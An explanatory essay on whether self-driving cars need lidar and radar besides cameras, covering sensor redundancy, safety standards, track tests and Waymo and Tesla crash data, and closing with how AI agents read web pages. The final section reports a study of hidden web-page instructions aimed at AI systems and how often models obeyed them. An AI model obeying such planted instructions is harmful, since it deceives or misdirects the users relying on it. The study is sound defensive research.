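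Boeing's redesigned software compares the readings from the two vanes and turns MCAS off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, which is safe because the 737 can fly without MCAS. One answer to Musk's question about which sensor to trust when two disagree is that the system doesn't have to choose if it has a safe default. A car whose sensors disagree about an obstacle can slow down, which is usually but not always safe.

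Air France Flight 447 had three probes for measuring airspeed, all of the same model. Over the Atlantic in June 2009, ice crystals blocked them at nearly the same time, according to the final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation agency. The computers detected that the speeds were inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected. The readings recovered within about a minute, but by then a pilot had pulled the nose up. The airplane stalled and fell into the sea, killing all 228 people on board. Having three probes helps when an insect blocks one of them, but not when weather blocks them all. The crew had a backup that didn't depend on the probes, a procedure for flying by pitch and engine power, but they didn't use it. A driver who suddenly has to take over from driver-assistance software is in a similar position.

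Voting can make a shared failure worse. In 2008, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on an Airbus A320 froze at similar angles during a test flight near Perpignan, France. The computers rejected the third sensor, which was working, and the airplane later stalled and crashed.

The aviation case closest to the argument from eyesight is "see and avoid," the rule that pilots must look out for other aircraft. In 1986, an airliner and a small airplane collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people. The following year, Congress required airliners to carry a collision-avoidance system. The system sends radio signals to other aircraft's transponders, uses the replies to calculate where those aircraft are, and warns the pilots. At higher altitudes, it also gives instructions to climb or descend.

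On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided at night near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. About two minutes earlier, the controller had told the helicopter crew about the airliner, and the instructor pilot replied almost at once that he had it in sight. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's analysis, he had probably picked out the wrong aircraft (Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*). Up to five airplanes were visible to the south as a tight cluster of lights. Most arrivals used a different runway, so he had reason to expect the airliner elsewhere. In the last half minute, the airliner was outside his night-vision goggles' field of view when he looked straight ahead. It also barely moved in his view, as is usual for an aircraft on a collision course.

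The controller should have been a second safeguard. But when a conflict alert sounded about 20 seconds before the collision, he asked the helicopter crew whether they had the airliner in sight, and they said yes, so both safeguards then depended on the same pilot seeing the airliner.

NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) cites a 1991 Australian study reporting that traffic alerts improve visual searches eightfold, and official guidance that pilots need about 12.5 seconds to recognize a threat and avoid it. The airliner's system called out "Traffic, traffic" 19 seconds before impact, which left the crew only about six seconds to find the helicopter. The alert didn't include a direction, and the system doesn't give maneuvering instructions at low altitude. Equipment that receives position broadcasts from other aircraft could have warned the crew 59 seconds before impact and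 announced where to look.

The NTSB blamed the helicopter route, which ran close to an approach path, and an overreliance on visual separation, among other causes. The accident is a clear example of trained people with good eyesight who needed a channel that didn't depend on sight. It doesn't show that eyes are inadequate for driving, since drivers rarely have to pick out a distant light among several others. Lidar and radar can detect pedestrians who carry no device, unlike transponder systems, which detect only aircraft that carry a transponder.

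### What the safety standards require

Two international standards each cover part of the problem. One of them, ISO 26262, covers faults in a car's electronics and software, such as a broken camera or a crashed computer. Engineers assign each hazard a level from A to D according to how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could control it. They may divide a level D requirement between two channels that each meet a lower level, but only if they can show that the channels are sufficiently independent. To show this, they analyze common causes of failure, such as a shared power supply, and failures that could spread from one channel to the other.

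A camera blinded by the sun isn't broken, so ISO 26262 largely doesn't cover it. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is inadequate. Carmakers have to look for conditions that trigger such failures, including unknown ones, and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. They can reduce it by improving the software, adding a sensor or restricting where the car drives. Neither standard requires lidar or any particular number of sensors, so a camera-only car can comply if its maker can support its safety case.

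A design can meet the first standard's requirement for separate hardware and still have trouble meeting the second. *The Safety Shell* (2023) simulated several ways of switching between driving channels. When the same shortcoming affected both channels of a two-channel design, collisions increased noticeably. Adding a third channel, even a limited one, helped the car keep driving safely.

### Mobileye's two subsystems

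Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies cameras and chips for driver assistance, has built the best-known design that uses separate channels. It developed one test car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone. In the car that combines the two subsystems, each builds its own complete model of the surroundings (Mobileye's *True Redundancy*). If one fails, the other can keep driving. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compared this to carrying both an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely they are to crash at the same time (Mobileye's *AV safety demands true redundancy*).

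The design would also require much less testing. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated that proving the safety of a complete perception system directly would take at least 1.5 trillion labeled images. Labeling them would cost about €1.2 trillion, a third of Germany's annual output. Mobileye argues that the system's chance of missing a critical object is the product of the two subsystems' chances, so it can test each subsystem separately to a much lower standard. It estimates that this would take tens of thousands of hours of testing, compared with hundreds of millions for a fused system.

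Weast calculates that if each subsystem goes 10,000 hours between dangerous failures, the pair should go 100 million hours. Human drivers average about 50,000 hours between injury crashes, so the pair would go 2,000 times as long. Weast says 10,000 times, but his figures don't support that.

Multiplying hours by hours gives hours only if each hour is treated as a separate trial, in which each subsystem has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. The calculation therefore counts two failures in the same hour as a joint failure even if they happen 40 minutes apart, which is too pessimistic for brief, independent failures. Shared causes are a far bigger problem, and they make the estimate too optimistic. If 5% of failures are shared, the pair fails about every 200,000 hours, only four times the human figure.

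*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which sets out Mobileye's approach mathematically, makes a weaker assumption. It allows two subsystems to fail together up to $c$ times as often as independent ones would:

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le c\,p^2$$

With three subsystems and a majority vote, the chance of a dangerous miss or false alarm is then at most $6cp^2$. If $c = 1$, each subsystem could make one miss and one false alarm about every 77,000 hours without exceeding a target of one dangerous mistake per billion hours. But if some failures have a common cause, the beta-factor model gives $c \approx \beta/p$, so $c$ increases as the subsystems improve. With $\beta = 5\%$ and one miss per 77,000 hours, $c$ would be nearly 4,000, and the rate of shared misses alone would be about 650 times the target.

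The 2017 paper gives two reasons to expect a small $c$. Radar works in bad weather but has trouble with irrelevant metal objects, while the reverse is true of cameras. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but the paper argues that the camera would miss real objects while the lidar would report false ones. The radar argument is sound, but the lidar argument is only partly right, because fog also weakens lidar's echoes, so both sensors could miss a distant pedestrian. The paper adds that false obstacles reported by lidar would slow the car, making any remaining mistakes less dangerous.

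Other causes affect even well-separated subsystems. A parked van hides a child from cameras, lidar and radar alike. Both subsystems might use the same incorrect map, or learn from labels by people who made the same mistakes. An attacker can design an object to fool camera and lidar together. And if both subsystems perceive the road correctly, the software that chooses what to do can still choose badly.

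At these failure rates, a company can't establish through testing that two channels fail independently without losing the savings from testing them separately. To show with 95% confidence that the channels jointly miss fewer than one hazard in 100 million, it would need about 300 million hazards with no joint miss, and it could use the same data to test the combined system directly. Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about separately written programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*.

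A company can set a useful upper limit on $\beta$ with much less testing. If radar and lidar detect all of 300 hazards that the camera missed, the shared fraction is probably below 1%. A camera that misses one hazard in 10,000 would have to encounter about 3 million hazards to produce those 300 misses. The channels together would then probably miss fewer than one hazard in a million, which is 100 times better than the camera alone but far short of the multiplied figure. The estimate applies only to conditions like those in the test, so fog, darkness and rain would need separate counts.

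### Redundancy in a camera-only car

Cameras can provide some redundancy without lidar or radar. Their views can overlap, and their software can detect objects in more than one way. Mobileye's camera subsystem, for example, recognizes vehicles by their appearance in a single image and also locates them by comparing views from several cameras. The second method could detect an object that the first doesn't recognize, if the images are clear enough.

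A camera-only car can also have duplicate computers, power supplies, brakes and steering motors. Tesla's Hardware 3 computer has two chips with separate power supplies, and Tesla said in 2019 that the car could keep driving if one failed. This only works if each chip can run all the essential software alone. A car that detects a problem can stop, so its backup only has to work until the car reaches a safe place.

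These measures protect against different failures:

| Failure | Overlapping cameras | Duplicate computer | Safe stop | Separate radar-lidar channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One camera breaks or gets dirty | Yes, where views overlap | No | Yes | Yes |
| One computer fails | No | Yes | Yes, if another can control the car | Yes, if it has its own computer |
| Fog, glare or darkness affects several cameras | Rarely | No | Only if the car notices | Often |
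| The network misreads a clear image | Sometimes | No, if it runs the same software | No | Usually |
| A van hides a child | Rarely | No | No | Rarely |
| The car perceives the road correctly but chooses badly | No | No | No | No, if both use the same planner |

The camera-only reply is strongest for hardware faults. A broken camera or computer is usually easy to detect, and a robotaxi that pulls over inconveniences its passengers but doesn't hurt them. The reply is weaker for fog and glare, because the car must first detect that it can't see, and if it stops in a highway lane in fog, it may get hit from behind.

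It is weakest when the network misses an object in an image that looks normal. The car has no reason to slow down, and a duplicate computer running the same network will make the same mistake. A second camera-based method could catch some of these errors, but Gottschalk and colleagues' results are a reason to expect that the two methods would share many of them. Driving more slowly still helps, because the car gets more chances to detect the object before reaching it, and a collision at lower speed does less harm.

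## What track tests and crash records show

On a test track, every car can face the same hazard at the same speed, so weather, traffic and route can't explain differences in the results. But the cars still differ in software, brakes and headlights as well as sensors. A few dozen runs also can't measure failures that happen once in a million miles.

The first car to pass the US government's new driver-assistance track tests uses only cameras to sense its surroundings. NHTSA announced on May 7, 2026, that the 2026 Tesla Model Y had passed, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. The four new tests cover automatic braking for pedestrians, lane keeping, blind spot warnings and intervention when a driver moves toward a vehicle in the blind spot. The car also passed the four original tests, which include forward collision warning and automatic braking before a crash (NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation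 Department Announces Tesla Model Y Is the First Vehicle*). The result applies to cars built on or after November 12, 2025.

The Model Y's pass shows that cameras are good enough for these eight tasks. Being first is weaker evidence, because most rivals hadn't yet taken the tests. Electrek's *Tesla Model Y first to pass NHTSA’s new ADAS tests* reports that the government had postponed the full program by a year at the industry's request, and that dozens of other models have the same basic features. The tests are pass/fail, so the result doesn't show how much margin the car had. They also don't cover Full Self-Driving, which NHTSA was investigating at the time over crashes in poor visibility.

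### Pedestrians at night

Radar doesn't depend on light, but cars that combined it with a camera didn't always do better in the dark than cars with only cameras. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, tested eight small SUVs on a completely dark track and described the results in *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022). The two best performers had both a camera and radar, but three others with both did about as well as the two with only cameras. A Volkswagen with only radar braked as well in the dark as in daylight, but it had been the worst of the eight in daylight. Its software couldn't reliably recognize pedestrians from the radar signal.

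*A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) describes a later experiment that varied what the pedestrian wore. Three SUVs from 2023 approached an adult dummy on a crosswalk at 25 mph. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective running jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The researchers also set the street lighting to one of three levels, including none, and ran each combination up to three times.

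| Car | Sensors | Trials | Hit the dummy | Average speed reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subaru Forester | cameras | 53 | 2% | 98% |
| Honda CR-V | camera and radar | 55 | 84% | 22% |
| Mazda CX-5 | camera and radar | 59 | 88% | 41% |

The camera-only Subaru hit the dummy once. The Honda never slowed for the jacket or the strips, and the Mazda never slowed for the strips, although it slowed for the same dummy in plain black. Strips on the joints make a pedestrian easier for human drivers to recognize because they reveal the movements of walking. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the braking systems may instead have detected a set of disconnected pieces. This is a worrying real-world case of people and networks making different mistakes, because road workers and emergency crews wear similar strips.

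The strips should hardly affect a radar echo, so the Honda and the Mazda probably received a usable signal and didn't respond to it. Many such systems brake for a pedestrian only if the camera confirms what the radar detects. If these two work that way, their radar couldn't trigger braking when the camera missed the pedestrian.

The experiment is good evidence that two cameras with good software can beat a camera and a radar with worse software. It can't show that cameras are better in general, because it included only three cars, and repeated runs of one car aren't independent tests of its type of sensor. The low speed also helped the cameras. With a half-second delay and braking at 7 meters per second squared, a car needs about 14 meters to stop from 25 mph but 75 meters from 65 mph. Low beams usually don't reveal someone in dark clothes from 75 meters away.

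The Forester was also the only one of the first ten small SUVs evaluated to earn a good rating in a tougher IIHS test of how well cars avoid hitting vehicles ahead, according to Carrier Management (2024).

### Thirty-six cars on a closed highway

The largest public comparison came from Dongchedi, a Chinese car website. In July 2025, it published tests of 36 cars with driver assistance on a real highway that it had closed to traffic. Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) describes the six scenarios:

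- The car ahead swerves away and reveals a stopped car.
- Construction blocks the lane at short notice.
- At night, a parked truck sticks out into the lane beside a construction zone.
- At night, an unlit car sits across two lanes, as if it had just crashed.
- A car joins from a ramp and cuts across the lanes.
- A model of a wild boar runs across the road.

Dongchedi then put 26 cars through nine city scenarios, including children running out from behind scooters. ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi's ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025) reports totals of 44 passes in 183 highway runs and 103 passes in 233 city runs. Subtracting the two Teslas' results from these totals gives the last row of this table.

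| | Highway runs passed | City runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model X | 5 of 6 | 8 of 9 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 9 |
| All other cars | 34 of 171 (20%) | 90 of 215 (42%) |

The camera-only Teslas finished ahead of lidar-equipped cars from several Chinese brands (InsideEVs' *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Outperforms Rivals In China’s Toughest Test Yet*). No other car passed more than three highway scenarios, according to the list in Visor's *Someone conducted the mother of all self driving tech tests*. Musk pointed out that Tesla had managed this without access to local training data. One car with lidar, the Leapmotor C10, drove into the back of a truck at night. Lidar easily detects something as large and solid as a truck in clear air, so the software was probably at fault.

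The city results were closer. Electrek's *Tesla tops 2nd Chinese self-driving test, with deadly results from some brands* ranks the Model X first, but the next two cars used Huawei's driving system, and the Model 3 finished behind several rivals. On average, Avatr and Aito cars did about as well as Teslas.

Each car attempted each scenario only once, so luck had a large effect on the results. For a car that passes five of six scenarios, the 95% confidence interval for its underlying pass rate is 36% to nearly 100%, and for a car that passes three it is 12% to 88%. The two Teslas failed different highway scenarios, and the cheapest of three Aito models avoided a truck that the most expensive one hit. Critics also said that Dongchedi had not used the same speeds and following distances for every car, and iChongqing mentions allegations of human interference and blocked sensors. Small differences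 in the ranking therefore mean little, but the highway gap between the Teslas and the other cars is too wide for luck alone to explain.

All the tests took place in good weather, and the city tests in daylight. In those conditions, a camera should provide most of the information a driver needs, and the results fit the idea that the processing gap matters more there than the choice of sensors. None of the tests covered fog, dust or glare, where lidar or radar should help most.

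### Waymo's 271 million miles

Track tests use hazards that someone thought of in advance. Crash records also include hazards that no one anticipated, but only those that occur where and when a fleet operates.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its number of crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the first three rows follow from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes.

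| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | 86% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. Even for the 3 serious crashes, random variation gives a 95% range of 0.6 to 8.8, or a reduction of between 85% and 99%. Among injury crashes, Waymo had 96% fewer collisions with other vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end collisions. Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and better sensors can do little to stop another driver from hitting the car from behind.

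Waymo has a commercial interest in appearing safe, so an independent check is valuable. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study, uses federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that, in the researchers' judgment, a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes, 22% qualified, including 64 that involved driverless Waymo cars. Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (Smart Cities Dive). That is a reduction of 68%, with a range of about 60% to 76% when only random variation is considered. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did.

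The reductions varied widely between cities. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives 76% for Phoenix, 71% for Los Angeles and 35% for San Francisco, while in Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than people's. Waymo itself reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different years and types of crash. Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate to match the streets its cars use most, and crowded streets have more crashes, so this adjustment probably explains some of the difference.

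### How definitions change the comparison

Companies that run driverless cars have had to report even very minor incidents to NHTSA, such as a car scraping its underside on a driveway. Human drivers don't report such incidents, and they leave about a third of injury crashes unreported. To correct for the unreported injury crashes, Waymo raises the human figure by nearly half. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be 74%, instead of 82%.

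NHTSA relaxed its reporting rules in 2025, just after June 16 according to Waymo (2025). A company's total number of reported crashes could therefore fall without any change in its driving. Counts of injuries and airbag deployments are safer to compare over time.

Counting crashes instead of crashed vehicles causes a larger error. In 2022, the United States had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company's figures count each of its own cars that crashes, so they should be compared with the crashed-vehicle rate. Using the crash rate instead would make the company look 1.8 times as bad relative to the national figure.

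Robotaxis also often drive empty, which lowers their injury rate even if the driving is no better, because an empty car has no occupants to injure. Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half of their miles in California (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Nobody was inside the Waymo in 31 of the 64 driverless crashes in the IIHS study (AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*). But empty cars can't explain most of Waymo's advantage, because injuries to pedestrians and cyclists fell by even more than injuries overall.

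Waymo compares its cars with average drivers because nobody knows how many miles careful and competent drivers cover. The human figures exclude freeways, and the only adjustment for time of day or weather comes from using the same cities. None of the five areas gets much snow. Waymo's record is strong evidence of a low average crash rate, but it can't establish human-level robustness in each difficult condition.

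### What a clean record proves

On July 22, 2026, Tesla's AI chief said that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). To see how much such a record proves, suppose that a fleet's true rate is $\lambda$ incidents per mile and that incidents occur independently. The chance of none in $n$ miles is

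$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda n}$$

This falls to 5% when $\lambda n = -\ln 0.05 \approx 3$, which gives the same 95% limit of $3/n$ as for the image tests. Statisticians call it the rule of three. For 380,000 miles, the limit is one incident per 127,000 miles, so the record excludes only higher rates.

Waymo puts the average human rate in its part of Austin at 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, or one per 308,000 miles. A driver at that rate would have a 29% chance of covering 380,000 miles without one. Tesla's record at that point was consistent with an excellent system, but it would also have been unremarkable for an average driver. "Notable" is undefined, so the claim could be true even if there had been a minor crash.

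Rarer outcomes need far more miles:

| Human rate to rule out | Miles needed with no such event |
|---|---|
| 3.25 injury crashes per million miles (Austin) | 0.9 million |
| 0.17 serious-injury crashes per million miles (Austin) | 18 million |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles (United States, 2013) | 275 million |

Researchers at the RAND Corporation calculated the 275-million-mile requirement in 2016. At 150 miles a day each, Tesla's 1,300 or so robotaxis would need nearly four years to drive that far. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to nearly 580 million. Waymo has driven almost 275 million miles, but it hasn't met the requirement either, because its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle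 died. Such crashes count even when the fleet's software did nothing wrong.

### Tesla's robotaxi crashes

Tesla's cars had driven nearly 2 million driverless miles by the end of September 2026. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counts 24 driverless crashes in the federal reports: three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. At least six of them therefore happened before Tesla announced zero notable incidents. The newsletter, which is very critical of Tesla, argues that crashes grew faster than mileage.

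For the driverless cars, the crash rate seems to have fallen instead. The nine crashes up to the end of July fall within or shortly after the first 380,000 miles, or about one per 42,000 miles. The 15 crashes in August and September came over roughly 1.6 million miles, or about one per 107,000. The crash and mileage periods don't match exactly and the counts are small, so the improvement could be partly luck, but these figures show no sign that the rate got worse.

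Whether Tesla's driverless cars crash more often than people depends on how many of the 24 crashes were serious enough for a person to report. If all of them were, the rate is about 12 per million miles, three times the human rate in the IIHS study. If only 22% were, as in that study, about five crashes count and the rate is about 2.6, below the human rate. The true share is probably higher than 22%, because NHTSA no longer collects reports of the most trivial incidents.

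The injury record may be more favorable. Motorhead mentions one driverless crash that sent someone to the hospital. At the injury crash rate Waymo gives for average drivers in Austin, human drivers would have about six such crashes in 2 million miles. If Tesla's cars really had only one, the chance of one or fewer at the human rate is about 1%. But Tesla's cars keep to low-speed routes and stop running late at night, when crash rates are higher, so they should have fewer injuries than the average driver.

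A person was driving the car remotely in five of Tesla's robotaxi crashes, three of them since Tesla began removing safety monitors in January 2026. In four of the five, the car had already stopped or couldn't continue on its own. Motorhead found no crashes with a remote driver in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. The Tesla crashes didn't happen because the network misread the road, but they show that some driverless trips depend on a person. In each one, a human brain was also working from camera images, although a delayed video feed makes driving harder than it is from the driver's seat.

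### Crashes with a person supervising

Tesla's customers drive vastly more miles than its robotaxis do, so their record contains far more data. Tesla says this record shows about nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers have. Motorhead uses federal reports on Tesla's driver assistance to count 950 crashes with airbag deployments in the first nine months of 2026, 414 of them off the highway. These crashes rose 186% off the highway and 160% on highways in a year. Mileage also grew, so risk rose only to the extent that crashes grew faster than miles.

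Neither side's figures measure what the cameras and software can do alone. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 20,000 miles and the driver catches 99% of them. The car then crashes once every 2 million miles, but without the driver it would crash 100 times as often. Relying on the software can also raise the crash rate, because a driver who trusts it may stop paying attention. Owners also choose when to switch the system on, and if they tend to take over in heavy rain, the hardest miles count toward the human record instead of the software's.

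| | Waymo | Tesla Robotaxi, driverless | Tesla customers' cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | cameras, lidar, radar | cameras | cameras |
| Responsible driver in the car | no | no | yes |
| Roads in these figures | city streets, without freeways | mostly low-speed routes | streets and highways |
| Miles | 271 million | nearly 2 million | far more than either |
| Mileage data | broken down by city | company total | company reports |
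| Crashes in federal reports | minor ones too | minor ones too | mainly severe ones |

IIHS found that only one driverless company, Waymo, volunteered its driverless mileage for the study period. Without mileage figures, researchers can count a company's crashes but can't calculate its crash rate.

### How many crashes come from poor sensing

Better sensors would be the obvious way to improve on human drivers if most crashes happened because people couldn't see. *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* (Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby, 2020) examined the causes of more than 5,000 police-reported crashes from a national survey. It sorted drivers' errors into five kinds: sensing and perceiving, predicting, planning and deciding, carrying out a maneuver, and incapacitation, which includes drunkenness and sleep. A crash could involve more than one kind.

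IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) attributes 23% of crashes to sensing and perceiving errors alone and another 10% to incapacitation. An automated car that avoided both problems but otherwise drove like a person would therefore prevent about a third of crashes. Planning and deciding errors, such as driving too fast for the conditions or following too closely, contributed to about 40%.

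Even the 23% overstates how often eyesight falls short, since it includes distracted drivers who weren't looking. A camera-only car that watches the road constantly could prevent many of those crashes, which supports Musk's argument that attention can make up for a lot. But better sensing might also prevent some crashes with several causes. For example, a speeding car that detects a pedestrian 30 meters earlier has more time to brake.

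The survey covers crashes from 2005 to 2007, before most drivers had smartphones, and only those between 6 a.m. and midnight. The shares could be quite different today, and the survey leaves out the hours when darkness and alcohol matter most.

Waymo's reductions of 82% to 95% are much larger than a third. The two studies cover different kinds of crashes, but the gap suggests that a large part of Waymo's advantage comes from cautious driving, such as keeping to the speed limit and leaving more space.

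Sensor limits account for a larger share of crashes as other causes disappear. If 5 of every 100 human crashes happened because the driver's eyes couldn't have picked up the hazard in time, a car with equivalent cameras and otherwise perfect software would still have those 5. It would crash 95% less often than people, and all of its remaining crashes would come from its sensors. So Dolgov could be right that weak sensing makes progress level off, even though limited eyesight causes few crashes today. The real number might be 1 or 15, and the IIHS categories are too broad to tell.

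### Failures of cars with every sensor

Several of the best-known failures of automated driving involved cars with cameras, lidar and radar. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. Its sensors detected her more than five seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. The safety driver wasn't watching the road.

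In October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the robotaxi then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Waymo's cars have also hit things that lidar detects easily. One hit a telephone pole in a Phoenix alley in May 2024 because the software gave too little weight to the damage a pole could do. In 2025, Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars after low-speed collisions with gates and chains, and later issued another recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. CBT News mentions several more recent recalls and federal inquiries. These failures came almost entirely from the processing gap.

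### A comparison that would isolate the sensors

Waymo's record is far better established than Tesla's, but the two fleets differ in software, maps, computers, routes, hours, remote help and years of driverless experience as well as in their use of lidar. Nobody outside Waymo could therefore tell from the crash records how much worse its cars would perform without lidar. A bad year for Tesla wouldn't prove that cameras are inadequate either, just as the Uber crash doesn't prove that lidar is useless.

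A fair test would use one company's cars, with the same computers, maps and routes. Engineers would build one version of the driving software for all the sensors and another for cameras alone, with equal time and computing power for each. Unplugging the lidar from the full version would make the comparison unfair, because that software would have learned to rely on it. Engineers would assign each trip to one of the versions at random, so both would get a similar mix of night, rain and difficult junctions.

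Waiting for injuries would take too long. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between crash rates $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs to drive about

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)}{(\lambda_1 - \lambda_2)^2}$$

miles. If the full version has Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and the camera-only version's rate is 50% higher, that is 117 million miles each. Researchers could instead count how often each version reacts too late to a hazard. If such events are 1,000 times as common as injury crashes, about 117,000 miles each would be enough for the overall comparison, though separate results for fog or unlit roads would take longer.

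The camera-only cars could keep their lidar as a backup. An independent program would use it only to brake when the cameras had missed something solid, which would protect the public, and each intervention would be recorded as a failure of the camera-only version. Radar could serve the same purpose in fog, where lidar might miss the same object as the cameras. The lidar interventions would also need checking for false alarms, because braking for a plastic bag would otherwise be counted as a camera failure.

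## Human senses as a model for other AI systems

Designers of other AI systems face much the same choice as carmakers. An agent that operates a computer can look at the screen or read the code behind it. A robot can handle objects with or without a sense of touch, and a speech recognizer can use one microphone or several.

Designers who want a system to work as people do can copy any of three things:

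- **The channel:** the system gets the kind of input that people get.
- **The experience:** it learns from the kinds of things people encounter.
- **The representation:** it encodes its input so that it treats two things as similar when people do.

A camera-only car trained on fleet video copies the human sensory channel but not human experience or representation. The channel determines the lowest achievable error. Experience and representation can change only the processing gap, which is how far the car's actual error exceeds that minimum.

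### Screenshots and page structure

A computer-using agent is a language model that clicks and types on someone's behalf. Some agents work from screenshots. Others read a web page's HTML (the code the browser draws the page from) or its accessibility tree (an outline that browsers keep for blind people's screen readers). The tree is much shorter than the HTML. In *Building Browser Agents* (2025), for example, a form field for a weight takes up more than 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines of the tree.

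In *Read More, Think More*, Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) gave the same models different versions of the page for 330 workplace tasks, such as ordering items and filling in forms.

| | Tree | Tree and screenshot | HTML |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (high reasoning) | 55.8% | 59.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 45.0% | 44.8% | 39.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b (high reasoning) | 46.4% | (no image input) | 27.6% |
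| Input tokens per step | 6,720 | 7,446 | 56,653 |

The HTML included styling that determines which element covers another, and the stronger models seem to have used it to avoid clicking covered buttons. The weakest model in the table often tried to use elements that didn't exist. Since the HTML contains nearly everything in the tree, the weaker models' losses came from difficulty processing it. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are no longer the strongest models, and newer ones can probably use the HTML at least as well.

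That experiment didn't test screenshots alone. In *A11y-Compressor* (2026), an agent completed 7.0% of its tasks from screenshots and 15.6% from the accessibility tree. Both versions failed on a flight-booking page with a privacy pop-up. The agent recognized the pop-up in the screenshot but clicked in the wrong places, and when it used the tree, it didn't realize that the pop-up blocked everything behind it.

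In *GUI vs. CLI*, by contrast, the best screen-only agent completed 59.1% of tasks, and the best agent using text commands completed 48.2%. Extending the set of commands raised the second figure to 69.3%, so the agent had been limited more by the available commands than by its ability to use them.

Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda (2026), in *RADAR*, sent agents to government websites in 166 countries to find out how to get a birth certificate. On a 10-point scale, agents that used screenshots averaged only 0.06 points higher than agents that read the page structure. Screenshots did better in 82 countries, including Israel and Peru, and page structure did better in 83, including Estonia and New Zealand. The agents graded their own attempts, with another model checking the logs, so small differences are weak evidence. But the large differences within some countries suggest that an agent that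 could use both would reach more services than one limited to either.

Screenshots can also use fewer tokens than text. *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, lists a screenshot-based system that needed about 1,200 tokens per step, while text-based ones needed 4,000 to 6,000. The raw code of a page can take up to 800,000 tokens.

### Text that only the machine reads

A web page's code can contain text that the browser never displays. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and the results of two internet scanning services for instructions aimed at AI systems, and confirmed 15,387. Some were meant to disrupt the AI or make it praise a product, while others were requests not to reuse the page's content. About 87% were invisible to people, and only 236 were definitely visible. The rest had disappeared or were on pages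 that wouldn't load.

They then had 13 models summarize pages containing such instructions. The models followed the instructions 3.9% of the time when given the page as plain text, and 1.1% when given its HTML or a structured snapshot. Plain text is riskier because removing the code also removes the signs that an instruction was hidden. When given the full server response, the models followed the instructions only 0.2% of the time, but more than a quarter of those runs failed, mostly because the input was too long. Summarizing a page is much less dangerous than acting on it, so these rates don't show how often a working agent would do something harmful.

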